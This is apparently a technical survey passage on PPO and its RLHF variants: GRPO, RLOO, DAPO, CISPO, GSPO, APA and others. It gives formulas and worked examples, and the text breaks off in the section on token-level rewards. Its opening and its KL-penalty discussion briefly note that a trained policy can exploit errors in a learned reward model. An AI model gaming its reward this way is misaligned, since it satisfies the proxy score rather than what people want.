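# Empirical and theoretical justification of PPO variants in reinforcement learning from human feedback

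## How PPO trains a language model on human preferences

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm, which means it improves a system's behaviour by letting it act, scoring the result and making well-scored actions more likely. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO later became the standard algorithm for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare answers from a language model, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains to score highly with that network. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied PPO in this way to a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*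 (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) scaled the method up to GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, to produce InstructGPT.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLHF as now one of several training stages, between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the reward comes from a check such as whether the final answer is correct. Both kinds of reinforcement learning use PPO and related algorithms. In RLHF, however, the reward is an estimate of what people want, and the model can learn to exploit errors in that estimate.

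In reinforcement learning terms, the language model is the policy, written $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$, which is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so this probability is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens.

### From demonstrations to a reward model

Training begins with supervised fine-tuning. Labellers write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them by next-token prediction. Ouyang and colleagues used about 13,000 prompts at this stage. The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the limits of imitation: ideal answers are expensive to write, qualities such as tone or harmlessness have no single correct answer to copy, and people often find it much easier to compare two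 answers than to write one.

The next stage therefore collects comparisons. Labellers for InstructGPT ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. To turn such pairs into a numerical reward, researchers use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every response a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and makes the probability of a preference depend only on the difference between two scores:

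$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $y_w$ is the response the labeller preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73 per cent chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95 per cent. The reward model is a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of token probabilities. Training minimises the average of $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the pairs, which makes the recorded choices as probable as possible.

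The formula uses only differences between rewards, so the data cannot determine the reward's absolute level. Adding a constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. The constant is also harmless later, because it changes every policy's expected reward by the same amount. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their reward model so that the labellers' demonstrations scored zero on average. A more serious limitation is that a single score has to represent many people's judgements. The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another on 72.6 per cent of comparisons, so a substantial part of what the reward model fits is disagreement between labellers.

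### The objective

In the last stage the policy trains to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model that came out of supervised fine-tuning:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} \,\right].$$

The prompts $x$ come from a dataset $\mathcal{D}$, and the responses come from the policy itself. The average of the logarithm over those responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference policy, which is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Ouyang and colleagues set it to 0.02. Ivison and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, used 0.05 and lowered it to 0.0325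 for runs with larger reward models.

Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy in the region where the reward model's scores are valid, since that model learned from the outputs of earlier policies. It also rewards variety in the policy's outputs, and in their style tasks it preserved coherence, which the labellers had not been asked to judge. They also noticed that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds could end at quite different distances from the reference, so for some experiments they fixed a target divergence and adjusted $\beta$ by up to 2 per cent per update to reach it.

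The objective has a known solution. If the policy could be any distribution at all, the maximiser would be

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, restates this classical result in a general form, together with a useful companion: on any prompt, a policy $\pi$ falls short of the maximum by exactly $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 1. With $\beta=0.5$ the optimal policy prefers the better one by odds of $e^{2}$, about 7 to 1. With the InstructGPT value of 0.02 the odds are $e^{50}$. At such a setting the exact optimum commits almost entirely to whatever the reward model scores highest, including its mistakes, so reaching the optimum of $J$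 is not obviously desirable.

Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. PPO approaches the problem by repeated small improvements.

### One action per token or one action per response

Reinforcement learning describes behaviour as actions taken in states, and text generation fits that description in two ways. In the response view, the prompt is the state and the whole response is one action that earns one reward. Theorists call this a contextual bandit. In the token view, each token is an action, and the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the text so far, which makes a response an episode in a Markov decision process. The reward model scores only complete responses, so its score arrives with the last token, $T$, while every token pays its own share of the penalty:

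$$r_t = -\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)} + \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } t=T,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For example, suppose a three-token response has a reward-model score of 2 and log ratios to the reference policy of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.7. With $\beta=0.1$, the token rewards are −0.05, 0.02 and 1.93. Their sum is 1.90, which equals the reward calculated for the whole response, $2 - 0.1\times 1.0$. The totals always match because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) likewise states that the KL divergence between two policies over whole responses equals the expected sum of their KL divergences at each token.

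The equality requires that later rewards count as much as earlier ones. Reinforcement learning often multiplies a reward that lies $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. At $\gamma=0.99$, the score of a 500-token response would count for less than 1 per cent of its value at the first token, and the two views would no longer have the same objective. According to Lambert, virtually all RLHF implementations set $\gamma=1$, because the score belongs to the response as a whole and there is no principled reason to shrink it for early tokens.

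Even when the totals are equal, the two views distribute credit differently. PPO usually takes the token view, which allows a separate estimate of how much each token helped. The response view gives every token in a response the same estimate. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) argues for the response view on the ground that no genuine reward arrives before the response ends.

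### One iteration of PPO

A standard PPO run keeps four networks in memory: the policy, the frozen reference policy, the reward model and a critic. The critic, $V(s_t)$, predicts the total reward still to come from a partly written response. At the start of each iteration, the current policy becomes $\pi_{\text{old}}$, preserved either as a copy or as a record of its probabilities. It generates responses to a batch of prompts, 512 in the InstructGPT runs. The reward model scores the finished responses, and the reference policy provides the probabilities needed to compute the penalty.

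Next comes the advantage of each token, an estimate of how much better that token turned out than the policy's average choice at the same point. The raw material is the critic's surprise at each step,

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

which is positive when the reward plus the new prediction exceeds the old prediction. Generalised advantage estimation, from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015), adds up the present surprise and the later ones with shrinking weights:

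$$\hat{A}_t = \sum_{l\ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, decides how far to trust the critic. At $\lambda=0$ the estimate uses only the next prediction. Such an estimate varies little from sample to sample, but it inherits the critic's errors. At $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=1$ the intermediate predictions cancel, and what remains is the reward that actually followed minus $V(s_t)$. This removes the bias from the critic's later predictions and brings in all the randomness of the rest of the response. The three-token example shows how much can hang on the choice, if the critic's predictions before the three tokens are 1.5, 1.6 and 1.2:

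| Token | Reward $r_t$ | Critic $V(s_t)$ | $\delta_t$, which is $\hat{A}_t$ at $\lambda=0$ | $\hat{A}_t$ at $\lambda=0.95$ | $\hat{A}_t$ at $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.05 | 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 1.6 | −0.38 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 1.93 | 1.2 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |

At $\lambda=0$, the update makes the second token less likely because the critic's prediction fell after that token. At $\lambda=0.95$, which Lambert gives as a common default for language models, the good final score outweighs that drop, so the update makes the token more likely.

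The policy then takes several gradient steps on the same batch. After the first step it no longer matches the policy that wrote the responses, and PPO corrects for this with the probability ratio

$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Maximising the average of $\rho_t\hat{A}_t$ without restraint invites very large changes to the policy. PPO instead maximises the clipped objective

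$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\big)\Big],$$

where the clip function replaces a ratio outside the range by the nearest end of the range. With $\varepsilon=0.2$, the value that both Schulman and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues used, the range runs from 0.8 to 1.2, and four cases cover everything that can happen outside it:

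| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | zero |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | remains |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.3 | remains |
| −1 | 0.7 | −0.7 | −0.8 | −0.8 | zero |

In the first row, a good token has already become 30 per cent more likely. The minimum is the constant 1.2, so the token contributes no gradient. The same happens in the last row, where the probability of a bad token has already dropped far enough. In the two middle rows, the policy has moved in the wrong direction, and the gradient remains to correct it. Clipping thus removes the incentive to move further in the favoured direction, but the ratio can still leave the range. All tokens share the same parameters, so gradients from other tokens can move a clipped token's ratio further out.

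While the policy takes these steps, the critic trains to reduce the squared error between its predictions and the returns estimated from the batch. The updated policy then becomes the new $\pi_{\text{old}}$, and the next batch begins. Ouyang and colleagues split each batch into eight parts and passed over it once. They trained on 256,000 responses in total, over about 500 iterations. Ziegler and colleagues passed over each batch four times.

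The first evidence for clipping came from simulated robotics. Schulman and colleagues tested each setting on seven tasks with three random seeds, scaling the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was −0.39 without clipping or a penalty, 0.82 with clipping at 0.2, and 0.74 with the best KL penalty instead of clipping. The policies were networks with two layers of 64 units that started from random parameters. Because RLHF starts from a pretrained language model, we can't tell from these results how much clipping matters there.

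### Two different limits on movement

PPO for language models restrains the policy in two ways that readers easily confuse, partly because both can take the form of a KL penalty. Clipping keeps the policy close to $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the version that wrote the current batch, so that the batch remains a fair guide to the effect of an update. The penalty in $J$ keeps the policy close to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which normally stays the same for the whole run, so that the reward model's scores remain meaningful. Schulman and colleagues also described a PPO that replaces clipping with a KL penalty, and theirs refers to the previous policy. Brown and colleagues write out an objective that contains both penalties. In the present notation, with $c$ as the price of a large step, it reads

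$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{old}}}\Big[\rho_t\hat{A}_t - c\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big].$$

Clipping and the reference penalty limit different things, so neither can replace the other. A token with a probability of 5 per cent that grows by a factor of 1.2 in each of ten iterations ends at 31 per cent, which takes the policy far from the reference even though every step stayed inside the clipping range. The reference penalty discourages distance from the reference over the whole run but does not cap any single step.

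In practice, the step limit may have no effect. The ratio equals 1 at the first gradient step on a batch, so an implementation that takes only one step per batch never clips, and Lambert reports that many language-model runs work this way. The exception is when the responses come from an outdated copy of the policy. Zhang says this is normal for language-model agents, whose long episodes finish at unpredictable times, and adds that the software that generates text and the software that trains the model can compute different probabilities even with identical parameters. In both cases, the ratio differs from 1 before training on the batch begins.

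The reference policy can also change during training. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), the second round uses the model from the end of the first round as its reference. Zhang penalises distance from the policy that generated the data, which removes the need for a separate reference model. These choices change the training objective as well as the course of training. If a run solved each round exactly, with the same reward model and with the previous solution as the new reference, then after $k$ rounds the policy would be proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{kr/\beta}$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original reference. A single round with the penalty coefficient reduced from $\beta$ to $\beta/k$ would have the same solution.

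### Variants and the two kinds of justification

Schulman and colleagues presented PPO as a family of methods, and *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) notes that the algorithm permits any surrogate objective in its inner loop. This report counts a method as a PPO variant if it keeps the basic cycle, in which a policy generates responses, a reward scores them and advantages weight the gradient, but changes one or more of the advantage estimate, the probability ratio, the limit on each step and the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. Simpler policy-gradient methods that drop the critic and the clipping are borderline cases, because PPO with one gradient step per batch nearly reduces to them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is not a variant, because it trains on stored preference pairs without a separate reward model or fresh samples, but the report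 includes it as a competing method for comparison.

A theoretical justification for a PPO variant is a proof that its update rule has some property under stated assumptions. An empirical justification is a measurement showing that the rule, as implemented, does better than an alternative under comparable conditions. Brown and colleagues describe PPO as performing well in practice while having "a heuristic motivation", so the two kinds of justification need separate examination.

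Proofs in this field come in several strengths:

- Each update improves: $J$ never falls from one iteration to the next. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) contains such a result for an idealised ancestor of PPO, derived from a bound on the effect of a policy change. The policy may still stop improving far from the best one.
- Convergence to a stationary point: the gradient of the objective shrinks towards zero. The end point may be a local maximum or merely a flat place.
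- Convergence to the optimum: $J$ approaches its highest possible value, often at a known rate. Such results usually need strong assumptions about what the policy can represent and how well it explores.
- A bound on samples: a stated number of responses or preference labels suffices to come within a chosen distance of the optimum with high probability.

These four are not strictly ordered from weakest to strongest. For example, an algorithm can converge and still get worse on some steps. When they concern $J$, all four also take the learned reward as given, so a policy can satisfy any of them and still give answers that people dislike.

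Experiments also report other quantities, the most direct of which is the reward model's score on fresh prompts. This score means little without the KL divergence, because a run can raise it by moving further from the reference. Win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge, human or model, prefers one system's response to another's. The InstructGPT evaluation mainly used win rate, comparing each model with the 175-billion-parameter supervised model. Benchmark accuracy is the share of questions with known answers that a model gets right, and RLHF experiments use it mostly to detect side effects. Ouyang and colleagues found that their first PPO models got worse at public language tests, so they added a term to the objective that kept the policy good at predicting its original training text.

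The measures can give different results for the same two systems. Brown and colleagues compared PPO with their own method on summarisation and dialogue, using a one-billion-parameter policy. The two methods scored about equally well on the penalised objective, but a language-model judge consistently chose the new method's responses over PPO's.

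## The changes proposed to PPO and the reasons given for them

Most variants of PPO change one part of the algorithm and keep the rest. Researchers justify these changes in four ways. Some derive a formula from stated assumptions. Some argue by analogy, for example that a method that compares responses suits a reward model trained on comparisons. Some want to save memory or computing time. Others saw training fail and changed the part they thought was responsible. These reasons carry different weight. Readers can check a derivation against its assumptions, but a fix for an observed failure helps elsewhere only if the same failure occurs there.

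### Advantages without a critic

The critic is usually about as large as the policy. In *ReMax*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2023) found that storing and training the critic took 46 per cent of GPU memory for a model with seven billion parameters, while the reward model took 4 per cent. They also argued that language models have little use for a critic. A critic predicts the outcome of an episode without running it to the end, which helps when episodes are slow to simulate or the environment behaves randomly. But a language model of this size usually finishes a response within ten seconds, its choice of token fully determines the next state, and the reward arrives only at the end.

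ReMax therefore returns to REINFORCE, a policy-gradient algorithm from the late 1980s. REINFORCE samples a response and moves the parameters along

$$\hat g = \big(r(x,y)-b(x)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

where $b(x)$ is a baseline, a number to compare the reward with. The baseline cannot bias the gradient as long as it does not depend on the sampled response. The average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ under the policy is the gradient of the total probability, and since that total is always 1, the average is zero. A good baseline does reduce noise. Without one, the raw reward sets the size of each step, and Li and colleagues saw rewards between −14.25 and 7.25 in a single small batch. ReMax uses the reward of the greedy response $\bar y$, which the model writes by always choosing the most probable token:

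$$\hat A = r(x,y) - r(x,\bar y).$$

The price is a second generated response for each prompt, in place of a trained critic.

Li and colleagues prove that this estimate equals the true gradient of the expected reward on average, and that training with a shrinking learning rate converges to a stationary point. Their proof that the greedy baseline gives lower variance than plain REINFORCE covers only a choice between two actions where the better action has a probability of at most one half. The variance can be higher than REINFORCE's once the better action dominates. For example, if the rewards are 1 and 0 and the policy picks the better action 90 per cent of the time, subtracting the greedy reward multiplies the variance by 81. Li and colleagues accept this and even see a benefit, because slower learning late in training discourages the policy from over-optimising the reward model.

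REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO) needs no greedy response. It samples $k$ responses to the same prompt and compares each reward with the mean of the others:

$$\hat A_i = r_i-\frac{(r_1+\dots+r_k)-r_i}{k-1}.$$

Kool and colleagues proposed the estimator in 2019, and Ahmadian and colleagues applied it to RLHF, treating the whole response as one action and including the KL penalty in its reward. The baseline for response $i$ uses only the other responses, which are independent of it, so the gradient remains unbiased. Each response serves both as a training example and as part of the baseline for the others.

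Ahmadian and colleagues wanted to avoid using PPO's four models, and they also argued that a fine-tuned language model has less need for PPO's critic and clipping. Both protect against noisy, destructively large updates, which are common when a policy starts from random parameters. They expected such updates to be rare in a fine-tuned language model because it concentrates its probability on a few tokens at each step. The critic's lower variance would then not justify its bias. They supported this hypothesis about pretrained models with experiments but did not prove it.

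*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which also samples a group of responses but keeps PPO's probability ratio and clipping. Every token in response $i$ receives the same advantage,

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

where $G$ is the size of the group. GRPO also moves the reference penalty from the reward into the loss, to keep the penalty out of the advantage. With $u=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ for a given token, the penalty is $\beta(u-\log u-1)$. The expression in brackets is never negative, and over tokens that the current policy generates it averages to the KL divergence.

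*DeepSeekMath* gives three reasons for replacing PPO's critic with a group-relative advantage. First, the critic requires additional memory and computation. Second, it is hard to train a critic to be accurate at every token when the reward arrives only with the last one. Third, reward models usually learn from comparisons between answers to the same question, and a group-relative advantage compares answers in the same way. This analogy supports subtracting the group mean, but it gives no particular reason to divide by the standard deviation, and *DeepSeekMath* does not derive that step.

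Unlike RLHF, the original GRPO runs trained their reward model on labels of whether mathematical answers were correct, not on human preferences. They also took a single gradient step per batch, so the clipping in the objective had no effect. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 responses per prompt. Lambert notes that GRPO runs often draw far more responses per prompt than other RLHF methods, because the advantage depends entirely on comparing responses within the group.

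REINFORCE++ normalises advantages over the whole batch. *reinforce plus plus* (Hu, 2024) presents it as more stable than GRPO and faster than PPO. The basic version needs only one response per prompt. For each token, it takes the reward minus the KL penalty summed from that token onwards, subtracts the batch mean and divides by the batch standard deviation. A second version, for several responses per prompt, first subtracts the mean reward of the prompt's responses and then normalises over the batch.

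*REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) supports this with a theorem about GRPO's advantage estimate. The theorem assumes that each reward is a common baseline plus independent Gaussian noise $\epsilon_i$, so that $\epsilon_i$ is the true advantage. GRPO divides by a standard deviation that itself depends on $\epsilon_i$, and the theorem shows that its estimate is biased, meaning that the expected estimate given $\epsilon_i$ is not $\epsilon_i$. The theorem is correct, but by this definition dividing by any constant other than 1 also causes bias. Batch normalisation is therefore biased too, even with an infinite batch, unless the noise happens to have a standard deviation of 1. RLOO is exactly unbiased. The important difference between GRPO and batch normalisation is that batch normalisation divides every prompt's advantages by the same number, which preserves their relative sizes, whereas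 GRPO uses a different number for each prompt.

Hu and colleagues also warn that GRPO's advantage explodes when the rewards in a group are nearly equal. The advantage is in fact bounded, since a normalised value in a group of $G$ never exceeds $\sqrt{G-1}$, but normalisation makes negligible differences count as much as large ones. For example, rewards of 0.501, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 produce the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. This matters with a learned reward model, because small differences between its scores may be noise.

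### One group of four rewards

In the table's example, four responses to a prompt earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, and there is no KL penalty. ReMax's result depends on the greedy response, so the table shows both possibilities. REINFORCE++'s result depends on the rest of the batch, which here is one other, easy prompt whose four responses all earn 1.

| Method | How it adjusts the reward | Advantage at reward 1 | Advantage at reward 0 |
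|---|---|---|---|
| ReMax, greedy response earns 0 | subtracts 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ReMax, greedy response earns 1 | subtracts 1 | 0 | −1 |
| RLOO | subtracts the mean of the other three | 1 | −0.33 |
| GRPO | subtracts the group mean, divides by the group's standard deviation | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| REINFORCE++, basic version | subtracts the batch mean, divides by the batch's standard deviation | 0.77 | −1.29 |
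| REINFORCE++, group version | subtracts the group mean, divides by the batch's standard deviation | 2.45 | −0.82 |

For GRPO, the group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the successful response gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433=1.73$. This follows Hu and colleagues in dividing by the number of responses when computing the standard deviation. Dividing by one less than the number of responses would give 1.5 for the successful response and −0.5 for each unsuccessful one.

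GRPO's two values are both 1.73 times RLOO's. The two methods therefore weight this prompt's responses in the same proportions, and the division changes only how much the prompt counts relative to other prompts.

The basic REINFORCE++ also gives 0.77 to all four responses to the easy prompt, because its baseline ignores how hard each prompt is. RLOO, GRPO and the group version of REINFORCE++ give those responses zero.

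### What the clipping removes

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, addresses a failure that its developers saw in their first runs with PPO and GRPO. The policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads its probability over possible tokens, fell quickly, and the responses to some prompts became almost identical. They blamed the upper clipping limit. At $\varepsilon=0.2$, a token with probability 0.01 reaches the limit when its probability rises to 0.012. A token with probability 0.9 would have to rise to 1.08, which is impossible, so the limit never restricts increases for tokens that are already this likely. The tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2, which fits this explanation.

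DAPO gives the two ends of the range separate values:

$$\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat A_t\big),\qquad \varepsilon_{\text{low}}=0.2,\quad \varepsilon_{\text{high}}=0.28.$$

The lower limit is unchanged, because with a looser one, updates could push the probabilities of unlikely tokens towards zero. Raising the upper limit makes little difference in a single batch, since the token at 0.01 now reaches its limit at 0.0128, but the effect adds up over many batches. If the token hits the limit every time, its probability passes one half after 22 batches under the old upper limit and after 16 under the new one.

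*DAPO* makes several other changes, which make the effect of the clipping range harder to judge on its own. GRPO averages over the tokens of each response and then over responses, so with one response of 100 tokens and another of 900, each token of the short response counts nine times as much as each token of the long one. *DAPO* reports that this penalises gibberish and repetition in long responses too weakly, and it gives all tokens equal weight instead. It also resamples prompts until the batch contains none whose responses are all right or all wrong, since those responses have zero advantage, and it softens the penalty for overlong responses. It makes these changes in training with a verifiable reward of 1 for a correct mathematical answer and −1 otherwise. It also drops the reference penalty, on the ground that a model learning long reasoning has to move far from where it started. That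 reasoning does not carry over to RLHF, where the penalty also keeps the policy in the region where the reward model is reliable.

The AI company MiniMax saw a related failure and chose a different remedy. According to *MiniMax-M1* (2025), words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck" often mark points where reasoning changes direction, and the base model gave them low probabilities. Their ratios jumped after the first gradient step on a batch, so clipping excluded them from the remaining steps. MiniMax took 16 steps per batch, so most of the learning from those tokens was lost. MiniMax also tried DAPO's higher limit but found it less effective in this setting.

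MiniMax's algorithm, clipped importance-sampling policy optimisation (CISPO), limits the weight on a token's gradient and never discards the token. Each token contributes

$$\mathrm{sg}\big(\min(\rho_t,\,1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\big)\,\hat A_t\,\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)$$

to the objective. The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ makes the optimiser treat the weight as a constant, so the gradient flows only through the logarithm. The table compares the factor that multiplies $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ under the two rules, with PPO's usual range and an upper limit of 1.2 for CISPO.

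| Advantage | Ratio | Factor in PPO | Factor in CISPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.3 | 0 | 1.2 |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| −1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | −1.2 |
| −1 | 0.7 | 0 | −0.7 |

CISPO keeps a gradient in the two cases where PPO has none. It also limits the weight on a bad token whose ratio has risen, so at a ratio of 5 the factor is −1.2 in CISPO and −5 in PPO. But CISPO gives up the defining feature of clipping, because it keeps pushing a token's probability in the favoured direction however far it has already moved. *MiniMax-M1* states that capping the weight biases the gradient slightly, and describes a general form with an optional mask that can restore PPO's cut-off. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) retains CISPO for a later family of models. It describes a lower limit of zero on the ratio, which has no effect because a ratio of probabilities cannot be negative.

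The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) places CISPO in a group of methods meant to preserve the gradient from important reasoning tokens while preventing drastic updates. Other methods in the group reduce a token's weight gradually as its ratio moves away from 1, or update only on the tokens where the policy is most uncertain. *ARLArena* (2026) observes that CISPO still treats each token separately and does nothing to keep the whole response consistent.

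Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), which Zheng and colleagues proposed in 2025, moves both the ratio and the clipping to the level of the response. *Workflow-R1* (2026) writes the ratio for a response $y$ of $|y|$ tokens as

$$s(\theta)=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y|},$$

which is the geometric mean of the token ratios. It replaces $\rho_t$ in the clipped objective, and the advantage is the same as in GRPO. Clipping now retains or removes an entire response, and all tokens in a retained response share one weight. *HISPO* (2026) gives the motive as the instability of token ratios and token clipping in long responses. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) gives a more theoretical one: the reward belongs to the whole response, so the correction for using an older policy's samples should belong to the whole response too.

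That argument for using the response as the unit supports the full ratio, without the exponent that GSPO adds for stability. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that the full ratio corrects exactly for the difference between the two policies but varies enormously, because it multiplies the ratios of all the tokens. The exponent reduces this variation but makes the correction inexact. If every token's ratio is 1.01, the full ratio is 2.7 for a response of 100 tokens and about 21,000 for one of 1,000 tokens, while GSPO uses 1.01 for both. *ReSPO* (2026) shows that, at a given length, weighting samples from the old policy by $s$ is like sampling in proportion to $\pi_{\text{old}}^{\,1-1/|y|}\,\pi_\theta^{\,1/|y|}$, so the longer the response, the closer the corrected distribution stays to the old policy.

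### Changes to the reward and the loss

PPO-ptx, the earliest of these changes in RLHF, is the objective with the extra term that Ouyang and colleagues introduced after their models got worse at public language tests:

$$J_{\text{ptx}}(\theta)=J(\theta)+\gamma_{\text{ptx}}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big].$$

Here $z$ is a passage of pretraining text, and the coefficient $\gamma_{\text{ptx}}$ is 27.8. The added term keeps training the model on pretraining text because the model had been forgetting some of what it learned in pretraining. The term also changes the training objective, so a proof that an algorithm maximises $J$ does not show how well it does on $J_{\text{ptx}}$.

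Pairwise proximal policy optimisation (P3O) starts from the constant that preference data leave undetermined in each prompt's rewards. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, point out that PPO can respond differently to two reward models that differ only by such a constant, since its critic has to learn it. P3O samples two responses to each prompt and uses only the difference between their rewards:

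$$\nabla J=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\big(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2)\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x)}\Big],$$

where $R$ is the reward with the KL penalty included. Rewards of 5 and 7 have the same effect as −1 and 1. The formula is an exact identity for the policy gradient, so P3O has a derivation behind it. To reuse a batch for several steps, P3O then adds probability ratios and clipping, and the identity does not cover the clipped version. The invariance to constants is also less distinctive than it looks. ReMax, RLOO and GRPO all subtract a baseline from the same prompt, which cancels the constant as well, and RLOO with two responses has exactly the gradient above.

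Advantage-induced policy alignment (APA) replaces the clipped objective with a squared error. Zhu, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment*, were responding to instability, inefficient use of samples and a tendency of PPO policies to collapse onto a few outputs. They started from the policy that maximises the advantage minus a KL penalty with coefficient $\eta$. Its token probabilities are proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\hat A/\eta}$, the same form as the optimum $\pi^*$ for whole responses. APA trains the policy to match this target directly, by minimising the average over sampled tokens of

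$$\Big(\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)-\frac{\hat A_t}{\eta}\Big)^2.$$

APA keeps the critic, which supplies $\hat A_t$. Its derivation has a gap because the loss omits the constant that makes the target probabilities sum to one. If a token has a reference probability of 0.2 and $\hat A_t/\eta=2$, its target probability is $0.2\times e^2\approx1.48$, which no policy can reach. The omission does little harm when $\hat A_t/\eta$ is small, so the theory describes the algorithm best when advantages are modest or the penalty is strong.

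Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO) gives PPO a reward at every token. In *DPO Meets PPO* (2024), Zhong, Shan and colleagues argue that PPO suits problems with many steps and informative rewards along the way, whereas RLHF usually gives it one score at the end. They obtain token rewards from DPO. If $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy for a reward and a penalty coefficient $\beta$, then because the next state follows with certainty from the chosen token,

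$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)} = r(x,y)-V^*(x),$$

where $V^*(x)$ depends only on the prompt. The log ratios therefore spread the reward over the tokens without changing which responses are best. Nobody has $\pi^*$, so RTO first trains a model $\pi_{\text{DPO}}$ with DPO and uses it as a substitute. PPO then receives the reward

$$r_t=\beta_1\log\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)}-\beta_2\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)},$$

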